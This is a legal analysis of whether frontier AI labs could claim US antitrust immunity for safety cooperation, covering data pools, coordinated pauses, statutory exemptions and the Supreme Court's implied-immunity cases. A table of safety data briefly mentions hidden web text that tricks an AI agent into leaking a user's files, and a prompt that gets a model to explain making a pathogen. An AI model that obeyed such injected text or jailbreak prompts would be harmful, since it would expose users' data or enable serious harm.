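# Antitrust immunity through regulation, and frontier AI's lack of a sector regulator

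## What antitrust immunity is, and which safety agreements would need it

Antitrust immunity exempts certain conduct from antitrust law. A company with immunity does not have to show that its agreement with a rival was reasonable, because the court never reaches that question. In the United States, Congress has written exemptions for some industries, including farm cooperatives and insurance. Courts have also inferred immunity for companies under close federal regulation, and have recognised it for companies that carry out a state's policy under the state's supervision.

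Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete hard with one another, and some want to cooperate on safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But the United States has no sector regulator for frontier AI, meaning no agency with statutory power to make and enforce binding rules for that one industry. It is therefore doubtful whether the labs could claim the kind of immunity that courts infer from regulation.

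Whether a safety agreement needs antitrust immunity depends largely on what the labs agree to do. Three hypothetical labs, A, B and C, could make either of two agreements. Under the data pool, they share reports of safety incidents and the results of dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network. Each lab then decides alone how to respond. Under the pause agreement, they promise each other to stop training and releasing models that fail an agreed test until all have clearance to resume.

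### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade, applies to both agreements. A violation can also be a crime. The U.S. Code, under *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*, sets maximum penalties of a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual.

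Section 1 applies only where there is an agreement, so it does not cover a lab that stops work on a model because its own staff think the model is dangerous. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, illustrates this with four versions of a coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. If each lab pauses voluntarily, under public pressure alone, there is little antitrust concern. If the labs sign a contract to pause, they run a considerable risk. If each lab signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports a rival's failed test, the arrangement is more defensible, though one firm's failure still restricts another firm's output. If a law orders the labs to stop, they are complying with the law, not conspiring, so they would not need immunity for stopping.

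An understanding between competitors can count as an agreement under antitrust law, even without a signed contract. OpenAI's charter contains a unilateral pledge that comes close to such an agreement. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead observes that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent.

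Labs will not trust one another to pause without firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and some penalty for cheating. But Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these features would also prove to a court that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the court must decide whether it is an unreasonable restraint. Courts have never read Section 1 literally, since every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw ordinary contracts. Some kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without studying the industry or considering the justification. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall into this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They look at the facts of the business,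 the history of the restraint and the reasons for it, and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

The law firm Holland & Knight believes that the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason would decide the outcome for an agreement to slow AI development. Courts use some judgment in making that choice. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to limits on televised college football because sports teams cannot offer a contest without agreeing on rules, but it still struck down the limits under the rule of reason.

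### The engineers' safety defence

Safety seems like the natural benefit for a lab to claim under the rule of reason. The main obstacle is a case the government brought in 1972 against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had 69,000 members. The society's code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. Members could not quote a client a price until the client had chosen an engineer, and they had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices. The society argued that clients who choose the lowest bidder get inferior work, which endangers the public.

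No court decided whether that was true. The trial judge thought the question unnecessary, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It held that the ban restrained trade on its face and could not be justified under the rule of reason, which considers only a restraint's effect on competition. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and an industry that believes it is an exception can make that argument to Congress. The Court noted that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can cause serious harm if badly made, and that exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

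The society also pointed to a federal law that required government agencies to choose engineers by a method much like its own. The Court rejected this argument because a buyer may choose not to compare prices, but that does not authorise sellers to impose the same choice on every other buyer. By that reasoning, official sympathy for an AI pause would do little to protect the labs that agreed to one.

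Under the Court's opinion in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineer who decides independently not to discuss price until he understands the job is still safe from antitrust attack. In a footnote, the Court also mentioned lower-court decisions that had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety, provided the restraints had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability. Justice Harry Blackmun went a little further in his concurrence. He thought the case did not require the Court to decide whether benefits other than competition could ever count in a restraint's favor, at least for the professions.

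Felstead suggests that a court might treat frontier AI more charitably because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. This is a fair argument, but the engineers could have made a similar one, since most people who drive over a badly designed bridge did not hire its designer. The labs can add that the possible harm is much larger, but nothing in the 1978 opinion makes scale a defence.

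### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents and can enforce their own states' antitrust laws. Private parties, meaning businesses and individuals who say they were harmed, bring most antitrust suits.

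Private plaintiffs have a strong incentive to sue. The U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024) lets anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation recover three times the damage, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. The Code's *Suits by United States; amount of recovery; prejudgment interest* (2024) lets the federal government claim triple damages too when it is injured, which could matter for labs that sell to federal agencies.

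Liability is also joint and several, so a winning plaintiff may collect the whole award from any one defendant. That defendant cannot then make the others contribute, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal antitrust law gives no right of contribution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs A, B and C carry out the pause agreement for a year. Business customers sue and prove that they paid $200 million more for existing models than they would have paid if newer ones had come out. The court triples that sum to $600 million, before legal fees. A made only a quarter of the affected sales, so its customers lost $50 million. The plaintiffs may still collect the full $600 million from A, twelve times the harm to A's customers, and A cannot recover any of it from B or C.

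### Four kinds of comfort

People often conflate different kinds of legal protection for safety cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, but that the available routes differ in how much they protect. The differences are easiest to see by comparing which plaintiffs each route protects against.

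| Kind of comfort | Justice Department and FTC | State attorneys general | Private plaintiffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The conduct is lawful | Can sue, but should lose | Can sue, but should lose | Can sue, but should lose |
| An agency promises not to sue | The agency that gave the promise stays out | Can sue | Can sue for triple damages |
| A statute limits damages | Can sue | Can sue, but for actual damages only | Can sue, but for actual damages only |
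| The conduct is immune | No federal antitrust case | No federal antitrust case; state antitrust law is a separate question | No federal antitrust case |

Lawful conduct is the most common of these and the least comfortable for a lab, which may spend years in litigation before a court accepts its winning argument under the rule of reason.

An agency's promise can come as a letter about one project or as general guidance. Under the Justice Department's business-review procedure, companies describe a plan and the department tells them how it may respond. There is little general guidance at the moment. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors, and they were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Even good guidance would offer limited protection,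 because enforcement priorities can change with an administration or within one, and a federal decision not to sue does not stop a state attorney general or a customer with a claim from suing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) is the main example of a statute that limits damages. Companies that form a research joint venture can limit their liability to actual damages by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC, though they can still be sued. The Act also requires courts to judge a contract to carry out such a venture under the rule of reason. Congress excluded agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of the members' products, and Felstead thinks this exclusion may leave development pauses outside the Act.

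Only immunity bars federal antitrust claims by every plaintiff. Because of this breadth, the labs' lawyers might want it even for an agreement they expect to defend successfully in court, and courts grant it sparingly.

### Why the data pool is usually safe and the pause agreement may not be

The data pool resembles existing cooperation between AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Courts would most likely judge such arrangements under the rule of reason, and Felstead expects most to survive.

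Enforcers have been encouraging about this kind of exchange. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, alluded to that statement when he invited labs to bring him their concerns about safety cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

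The pool is safe under antitrust law only if its contents are technical. Sharing release dates, prices or customer lists would let the labs compete less aggressively without discussing it, and access to a rival's unreleased model might reveal some of the same information. Agreeing on how much safety is enough is a less obvious danger. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. That case fell under European law, but Roger Alford, a former senior official of the Antitrust Division, sees a similar risk for American labs that agree to hold back safety measures.

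The pause agreement is much harder to defend. In form, it is a promise among direct competitors not to make or sell certain products for a time, which is close to the textbook description of an output restriction. The 2014 statement does not help, because it dealt with technical threat information and did not address coordination over output or release timing.

Antitrust lawyers disagree about whether an agreement among AI labs to pause would be illegal. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever the motive, and that the labs had made things difficult for themselves by talking about slowing down. David Lawrence, formerly policy director of the Antitrust Division, argues instead that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints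 protects them. That doctrine covers a restraint that is subordinate to a legitimate transaction. In the classic case, from 1711, a man sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer nearby for a limited time. The court upheld the promise because it made the business worth buying.

Lawrence's argument would be strongest if the labs ran a real joint testing programme and could show that it would not work unless they held back models that failed. The pause agreement defined above includes no such programme, only a promise to stop. A court could well call it a naked restraint and apply the per se rule. If the court applied the rule of reason instead, the labs would still have to overcome the engineers' case, and they could not rely on safety alone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether agreed slowing should count as ordinary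 safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Under present law, a cautious general counsel would assume that it needs protection and would want to know whether any exists.

### The order of the questions

A court deciding whether conduct is immune from antitrust law starts with the text of the statutes. Congress may have included an express exemption, which takes named conduct out of antitrust law, or a savings clause, which keeps antitrust law in force alongside the regulation. If the text does not settle the matter, the court can consider implied immunity. It infers immunity from a federal regulatory statute only when that statute and antitrust law cannot both apply to the same conduct, which it decides using the Supreme Court's four-factor test. Finally, a state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law if it has plainly chosen to displace competition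 and its officials actively supervise what the companies do.

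## The first check: does a statute grant an exemption or preserve antitrust law?

Courts begin with the words of the statute because implied immunity is an inference about what Congress would have wanted. Lee (2015), in *The Implied Antitrust Immunity Analysis of Credit Suisse v. Billing*, describes the doctrine as a response to silence. Congress regulates an industry without stating whether antitrust law still applies, and judges have to work out the answer. An express exemption or a savings clause preserving antitrust law usually settles the question. An express exemption also weighs against immunity for conduct it leaves out, since Congress evidently knew how to exempt conduct when it wanted to.

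A savings clause does not always preserve antitrust law, because some are vague. The securities statutes preserve other legal remedies without naming antitrust law, and the Supreme Court still inferred antitrust immunity under those statutes in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). It is much harder for a court to infer immunity when the clause names the antitrust laws.

### Telecoms: no immunity, but some deference

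The Telecommunications Act of 1996 has a clause of the stronger kind, under which nothing in the Act may "modify, impair, or supersede the applicability of any of the antitrust laws". The Supreme Court applied those words in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) and refused to find immunity, though lawyers for regulated companies like to cite the case.

The 1996 Act required the old local telephone monopolies to share their networks with new competitors. Verizon, the incumbent in New York, had to give rivals access to the systems they used to order service for their customers. In late 1999 the rivals complained that Verizon was leaving many orders unfilled. The Federal Communications Commission and New York's Public Service Commission investigated. Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury under a consent decree with the federal agency, and $10 million to its rivals under the state's orders.

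The day after the consent decree, a New York law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T, one of those rivals, filed a class action. The firm claimed that Verizon had neglected the rivals' orders so as to discourage customers from switching, and that this was monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers the conduct of a single company.

The savings clause in the 1996 Act ruled out immunity, even though Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, thought the Act was in some respects "a good candidate for implication of antitrust immunity". Regulators supervised the sharing closely, and an antitrust court might easily contradict them.

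The law firm still lost, because Scalia reasoned that the clause preserved existing antitrust claims but did not create new ones. Antitrust law generally lets a company, even a monopolist, choose whom it deals with, and the law firm needed the Court to widen the narrow exceptions to that rule. Scalia declined, partly because regulators were already policing the problem. He wrote that where there is a "regulatory structure designed to deter and remedy anticompetitive harm", antitrust enforcement is likely to add little, and judges may condemn legitimate conduct by mistake.

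Regulation can influence an antitrust case even when Congress has barred immunity. Lee reports the criticism that *Trinko* and *Credit Suisse* intrude on Congress's role by letting courts favour regulation over antitrust enforcement. The criticism has some force against *Trinko*, because Congress had expressly addressed how regulation and antitrust law should fit together. The Court's answer is that its decision did not change existing antitrust liability.

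That answer also shows why *Trinko* would do little for the pause agreement. Verizon was resisting a new duty to help its competitors, while labs that promised one another to stop selling models would be asking a court to relax one of the oldest prohibitions in antitrust law. Scalia wrote in the opinion that collusion is "the supreme evil of antitrust". The deference in *Trinko* also depended on regulators who were protecting competition, which an agency that checks only whether a model is dangerous does not do. The case would be more useful to a single lab defending its decision not to share a model with a rival.

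### Nuclear power and finance

Antitrust law can still apply to a technology that is dangerous and closely regulated, as it does to nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors, writes detailed safety rules for them and can order an operator to shut one down. Yet under section 105 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nothing in the Act "shall relieve any person from the operation of" the antitrust laws.

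Besides preserving those laws, Congress gave the Commission a role in enforcing them. The Commission must tell the Attorney General about any use of nuclear material or atomic energy that appears to violate them. If a court finds that a licensee broke antitrust law in its licensed activity, the Commission can suspend or revoke the licence. For decades it also checked reactor construction applications for antitrust problems, until Congress ended that review for new applications in 2005.

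The same statute leaves room for a good deal of safety cooperation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they share lessons from equipment failures and evaluate one another's plants. This arrangement is quite similar to the data pool. But the Act would not protect two competing operators that agreed to keep reactors offline without an order from the Commission, even if their safety concerns were sincere.

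The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has a savings clause much like the one in telecoms. It provides that nothing in the Act or its amendments to other laws shall change the operation of the antitrust laws "unless otherwise specified". A bank therefore cannot argue that Dodd-Frank's many new rules displaced antitrust law by implication. But the clause covers only Dodd-Frank and its amendments, so it does not cancel immunity that rests on older securities statutes, including the immunity the Court recognised in *Credit Suisse* in 2007.

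### Exemptions for insurers and airlines

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 is the best-known antitrust exemption for a regulated industry. It followed *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), a case about alleged price-fixing and boycotts in which the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act applies to insurance. According to Lee, insurers feared that some of their ordinary practices had become illegal, and states feared losing their power to tax the industry. The House of Representatives wanted a blanket exemption, but the Senate rejected it. Congress settled on a conditional exemption, under which federal antitrust law applies to the "business of insurance" only "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State law".

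Each part of that wording limits the exemption. In *Union Labor Life Insurance v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer used a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. The Supreme Court considered whether the practice spread policyholders' risk, whether it was integral to the relationship between insurer and insured, and whether it involved only companies within the insurance industry. It held that the review was not the business of insurance, even though an insurer had arranged it. The Act also leaves the Sherman Act in force against boycotts, coercion and intimidation.

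Congress narrowed the exemption again in January 2021 by restoring federal antitrust law for health insurance, but it continued to exempt agreements to collect and share historical loss data. Health insurers may pool their records of past claims, but they may not rely on the exemption to agree on premiums.

Congress made state regulation a ground for antitrust exemption only in insurance, so an AI lab cannot claim the McCarran-Ferguson exemption by showing that a state regulates it. Companies in other industries that rely on a state's policy must meet the separate conditions of state-action immunity.

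Congress let the Transportation Department decide which airline agreements deserve antitrust immunity. Airlines can submit agreements about international service to the department. It must reject one that substantially reduces competition unless the agreement meets a serious transportation need or brings important public benefits, and no less anticompetitive alternative could do the same. To give an approved agreement immunity, the department must also decide that the public interest requires an exemption. It can grant the exemption only "to the extent necessary" for the approved transaction to go ahead.

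Northwest and KLM received antitrust immunity in 1993, and later airline alliances have used theirs to set fares and schedules together, which would ordinarily be a serious antitrust violation. The Department of Transportation reviews each agreement before granting immunity, and it can attach conditions or reconsider. In September 2025 it ordered Delta and Aeromexico to end a joint venture it had immunised, but an appeals court put the order on hold that November. No federal agency has a comparable power to immunise an agreement among AI labs.

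### The cybersecurity exemption of 2015

The exemption closest to AI safety is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, "it shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws" for private companies, for cybersecurity purposes, to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. They do not need to involve the government.

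The exemption provides immunity for the exchanges it covers. It also applies to some state antitrust claims, because the Act defines antitrust laws to include state antitrust law that is consistent with the federal law, according to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*. A customer therefore could not avoid the exemption simply by suing under an equivalent state statute.

The exemption is in force at the start of December 2026 but is due to expire that month. Congress originally passed the Act for ten years, ending on 30 September 2025. The law lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026. According to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the extension that President Trump signed on 3 February was retroactive to the original expiry date. A stopgap funding law then extended the Act from the end of September to 11 December 2026, the expiry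 date given in MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

What happens after 11 December is uncertain. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported in December that some lawmakers feared the bill would fail and that Congress had not yet agreed on a new funding plan. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a separate long-term renewal has stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul insists that it include a provision on speech.

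If the Act lapsed, its protections would continue to cover information shared before expiry, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted before the first renewal. Sharing during a gap is riskier. Congress covered the earlier gaps retroactively, but nothing guarantees that it will do so again. Labs that want the exemption should keep dated records of what they exchange and check the Act's status before each exchange.

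It is harder to determine which AI safety data the exemption covers. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describes a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. Congress wrote these definitions for people who defend computer networks, and they fit some of the pooled data well and some of it badly.

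| Safety data | Does the exemption cover it? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How intruders broke into a lab and what they stole | Yes | It describes a method of attack and the harm from an incident |
| A flaw that lets hidden text on a web page trick an AI agent into leaking a user's files | Very probably | It is a vulnerability that threatens the confidentiality of data |
| Unknown software flaws that a model found during a hacking test | Yes, if the labs share them to protect the affected systems | They are security vulnerabilities |
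| A model's overall score on that hacking test | Doubtful | It measures skill without identifying a particular flaw or attack |
| A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen | Doubtful | It defeats a safeguard, but the resulting danger is not to an information system |
| Results of a biological-weapons test | Usually no | The threat is to people, not to a computer system or its data |

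The labs can argue that the doubtful cases qualify, because the definition of an indicator ends with a broad category, "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat". A high score on a hacking test might help defenders prepare for attacks, and a prompt that defeats one safeguard might also work against another that protects private data. But the exchange must have a cybersecurity purpose, and the Act excludes conduct that merely violates consumer terms of service, which may describe many attempts to misuse a chatbot.

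Before sharing an indicator, a company must also check for personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat and remove it, or use a technical tool that does so. Labs that shared raw logs of users' conversations without this step would have trouble showing that they had acted under the Act.

The exemption also has an outer limit. Under another provision of the Act in the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act permits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation or boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". A lab's report of a break-in could be exempt, but a note in the same report about the lab's next release date would not be. The pending House bill would not obviously change this. MeriTalk reports that the bill would add a definition of AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. That scope is narrower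 than AI safety as a whole.

### Lower damages for research ventures

Labs whose safety work falls outside the cybersecurity exemption could look to the NCRPA, the statute that limits damages for research joint ventures. Congress passed it in 1984 to encourage joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Its definition of a joint venture includes the collection, exchange and analysis of research information, so labs could probably structure much of the data pool, or a joint testing programme, to fit that definition.

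The rule of reason applies to such a venture automatically, but the limit on damages applies only if the members notify the two federal agencies within 90 days of signing their written agreement. The limit covers only conduct within the scope of the notice, and a successful plaintiff can still recover interest and legal costs in addition to actual damages. The rule of reason and the damages limit also apply to claims under similar state laws. A defendant may recover its legal fees if the plaintiff's claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

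None of this gives the venture immunity, because a customer can still win if the venture unreasonably harms competition, and the government can still ask a court to stop it. In the earlier example of three labs whose pause cost customers $200 million, single damages would reduce the award from $600 million to $200 million before interest and costs, but the labs would still be liable.

The pause agreement would probably not qualify even for that saving. Felstead identified the Act's exclusion of restrictions on marketing as an obstacle, but another exclusion applies more directly to a halt in training. A venture may not restrict its members' participation in other research and development unless the restriction is reasonably required to prevent misuse of proprietary information. A promise by each lab to stop training its own models would restrict that outside research for public safety, not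 to prevent such misuse.

A later amendment gives similar protection to organisations that develop technical standards. This could help a body that writes a common test for dangerous capabilities. But the protection does not extend to the companies taking part, so the labs could not use it to protect an agreement about what they would do when a model failed the test.

### The two agreements under this check

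The data pool has partial statutory immunity. While the 2015 Act remains in force, the labs can safely exchange reports of break-ins, software vulnerabilities and ways to defend against them, provided they follow its conditions. They would probably need to rely on the rule of reason for biological tests and general capability scores, perhaps with the NCRPA's limit on damages. This is tolerable because most of the pool is likely to be lawful anyway. But the labs should keep the exempt material separate from the rest, so that a dispute about a capability score does not extend to everything they have shared.

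An exemption for sharing one kind of information does not cover a promise to limit output, and the usual error is to read it as if it did. Suppose lab A discovers that its new model can break into hospital networks, and sends labs B and C details of the vulnerabilities the model exploited. The exemption probably covers that message. If the three labs then agree not to release any model with similar abilities, that agreement is separate from the message, and an exemption for the message does not make the agreement legal.

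The labs' best reply would probably fail. They could argue that the 2015 Act protects "assistance" in mitigating a cybersecurity threat as well as information, and that keeping a dangerous hacking model off the market mitigates a threat. But the exemption applies to information that companies exchange or assistance that they provide, and a promise to withhold one's own product from everyone is an odd form of assistance. A pause would also require the labs to discuss when they will train and release models, which looks very much like future competitive planning. Even if the argument succeeded, it would protect only a pause over cybersecurity, not one over biological weapons or loss of control.

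An agency could not correct the problem by adopting a more generous interpretation. Mondaq draws a comparison with the Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 policy statement on the antitrust exemption for workers who organise. The Commission could interpret an exemption that Congress had already enacted, but it could not create a new one. Likewise, the Justice Department could publish guidance on the 2015 Act, but that guidance could not extend permission to share threat data to cover a pause.

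Members of Congress have proposed exemptions for AI safety cooperation, but pending bills give the labs no protection. Congress also has not created a sector regulator for frontier AI, so there is no regulatory statute with a savings clause that could preserve antitrust law and rule out immunity. Because no statute expressly exempts the pause agreement, the labs would have to argue that a court should infer an exemption.

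## How the Supreme Court built the test for implied immunity

Implied immunity requires a statute, because the antitrust laws are Acts of Congress and only Congress can repeal them or narrow their reach, whether expressly or by implication. A court therefore cannot infer immunity solely because a cabinet secretary urged competitors to cooperate or a president praised their agreement in an executive order.

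Courts are reluctant to infer immunity even when there is a statute. In 1963 the Supreme Court called it "a cardinal principle of construction that repeals by implication are not favored". In *Securities Regulations and Antitrust Laws*, Israel, Singer and colleagues (1975) found only two cases in which the Court had granted implied immunity under an agency other than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Both involved the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines. In *Pan American World Airways v. United States* (1963), the Court relied on the Board's duty to consider competition and monopoly, as an antitrust court would, when reviewing airlines' practices.

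### Plain repugnancy

A court must find a "plain repugnancy", or clear contradiction, between the regulatory statute and antitrust law before it infers immunity. The standard comes from *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), in which the government sued to stop two large Philadelphia banks from merging. The Bank Merger Act of 1960 required the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, to review certain mergers and decide whether they served the public interest. The Comptroller had approved this merger, and the banks argued that his approval exempted it from antitrust law.

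The Court disagreed because it saw no evidence that Congress wanted the Comptroller's review to replace antitrust enforcement. As Israel and colleagues point out, the Comptroller could consider a merger's effect on competition but did not have to give it any particular weight. His approval also permitted the merger without requiring it, so the banks could obey both statutes by staying separate. The Court had reached a similar result in *United States v. RCA* (1959), where the Federal Communications Commission had approved a deal between television stations.

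Later opinions also use the phrases "clear repugnancy" and "clearly incompatible". The Court treats all three phrases as the same standard.

### Silver: no agency review, no immunity

The Court turned this standard into a usable test in four cases about the securities industry, where Congress had based regulation on cooperation among competitors. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required stock exchanges to register with the SEC and write rules to discipline their own members. That made each exchange a self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that makes rules for its members under a government agency's review. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC before joining the Supreme Court, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it.

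Harold Silver opened a business in Dallas in 1955 to trade municipal bonds, and in 1958 added a firm to trade corporate shares outside the exchanges. Dealers in that market learned prices by constantly talking to one another, so they depended on direct telephone wires to other firms. Silver arranged wires to ten members of the New York Stock Exchange, and the Exchange gave most of them temporary approval. In February 1959 it ordered its members to disconnect him. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, and officials told him the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. By his account, one of his firms soon stopped operating and the other shrank. He sued for triple damages.

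In an unregulated industry, Silver would have won easily. The Exchange and its members had jointly refused to provide a service that a competitor needed, which would have been a group boycott and illegal per se. The members had promised to obey the Exchange when they joined, but the Supreme Court wrote in a footnote that a "blanket subscription to possible future restraints" does not excuse those restraints when they occur. The same rule would apply to labs that promised in advance to follow whatever result an agreed safety test produced.

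The Exchange replied that the 1934 Act required it to police its members' dealings with outsiders. The trial judge thought this duty did not extend to trading away from the Exchange. The appeals court thought it did, and concluded that the Exchange was exempt from antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), Justice Arthur Goldberg accepted that the duty covered the wires but rejected the exemption. He wrote that courts should try to reconcile the two statutes and should infer a repeal of antitrust law "only if necessary to make the Securities Exchange Act work", and even then only as far as necessary.

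Immunity was unnecessary because the SEC had no part in the decision about Silver. It could ask the Exchange to change a rule, but it had no power to review how the Exchange applied the rule to a particular dealer, so an antitrust suit could not contradict an SEC decision. No official checked whether the Exchange was injuring a competitor without a good regulatory reason, and Goldberg thought antitrust law was well suited to do this.

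Goldberg recognised that self-regulation requires some restraints on trade. He left the Exchange free to justify a particular action by showing that it served the purposes of the 1934 Act, and he thought the rule of reason was flexible enough to allow this. But punishing a dealer without telling him why or hearing his answer served none of those purposes. The Exchange lost on that ground alone, and the Court never decided whether the Exchange's suspicions about Silver were sound. Goldberg wrote that the question of exemption would have been different if the SEC had been able to review the Exchange's decision.

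### Gordon: a price-fixing agreement the SEC supervised

The Court took up that question twelve years later, in a case about brokers' fixed commissions. In 1792 New York brokers signed the Buttonwood Tree Agreement, promising to charge a commission of at least a quarter of one per cent. Their successors were still fixing commissions in 1971, when Richard Gordon sued on behalf of small investors. He challenged the fixed rates on trades below $500,000 and asked for $1.5 billion in triple damages.

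In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the exchanges. Congress had given the SEC specific power, in Section 19(b)(9) of the 1934 Act, to change an exchange's rules about "the fixing of reasonable rates of commission" if the exchange had refused a request to do so.

The SEC had also used its power. A study it announced in 1958 led the New York exchange to reduce some commissions. In 1963 the SEC published a six-volume report on the securities markets that criticised the rate structure. In 1968 it began sending the exchanges specific proposals, and they adopted discounts for orders of more than 1,000 shares. It then required them to abolish fixed commissions from 1 May 1975. The Supreme Court found active supervision even though the SEC had let several earlier rate changes pass without comment.

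For past commissions the conflict was plain, since the SEC had permitted exactly what antitrust law prohibited. It was harder to see for future commissions, because the SEC had banned the fixed rates by the time the Court ruled in June 1975, and an antitrust injunction would only have repeated that ban. The Court still found a conflict, because the SEC had power to reintroduce fixed rates under certain conditions and could not use that power if an antitrust court prohibited them permanently.

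This went further than *Philadelphia National Bank*. Like the banks, the exchanges could have obeyed both laws, since they could have let each broker choose his own price. But the SEC had been deciding for years whether the whole industry should have fixed prices and at what level. The Justice Department's brief in a later case, *Credit Suisse First Boston v. Billing*, quotes the Court's view that the SEC's approval was "not significantly different" from an order to fix rates.

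The Justice Department argued that the exchanges should lose, while the SEC argued that they should win. Justice Potter Stewart voted with the rest of the Court but warned that it had never held that antitrust law stops applying "simply because a federal agency has jurisdiction" over a defendant's activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Clear Incompatibility” Between Antitrust and Securities Laws Implies Antitrust Immunity*.

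### NASD: approval by long acceptance

On the day it decided *Gordon*, the Court also ruled on restrictions in the market for mutual-fund shares, in *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers, Inc* (1975). The defendants included funds, the firms that sold their shares, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a self-regulatory organisation for brokers and dealers.

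Congress had already limited competition in this market. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, dealers had to sell fund shares to the public at the price in the fund's prospectus. A fund could also restrict the transfer of its shares if the restriction matched its registration statement and broke no SEC rule. The Justice Department accused the defendants of going beyond these limits by agreeing to restrict sales and fix resale prices when dealers and investors traded fund shares among themselves.

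The Court gave separate reasons for immunising two parts of this conduct. It immunised the restrictions in the funds' contracts with dealers because Congress had given the SEC specific authority to make the final decision on whether, and how far, to tolerate them. The SEC had never made a rule about these restrictions, but the Court did not regard this as neglect, because Congress had wanted the funds to take the initiative and the SEC had accepted their restrictions for more than three decades. The Court took this acceptance as "an informed administrative judgment" that the restrictions were appropriate.

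The NASD and its members had also worked together to encourage the restrictions, and the SEC had never specifically approved this joint effort. Here the Court relied on the SEC's pervasive supervision of the association and its members. The SEC could monitor what they did, it had a history of using its authority, and an antitrust suit would risk "duplicative and inconsistent standards". According to the Justice Department, it also mattered that the joint effort promoted the same kind of restriction that the SEC had approved for nearly 35 years.

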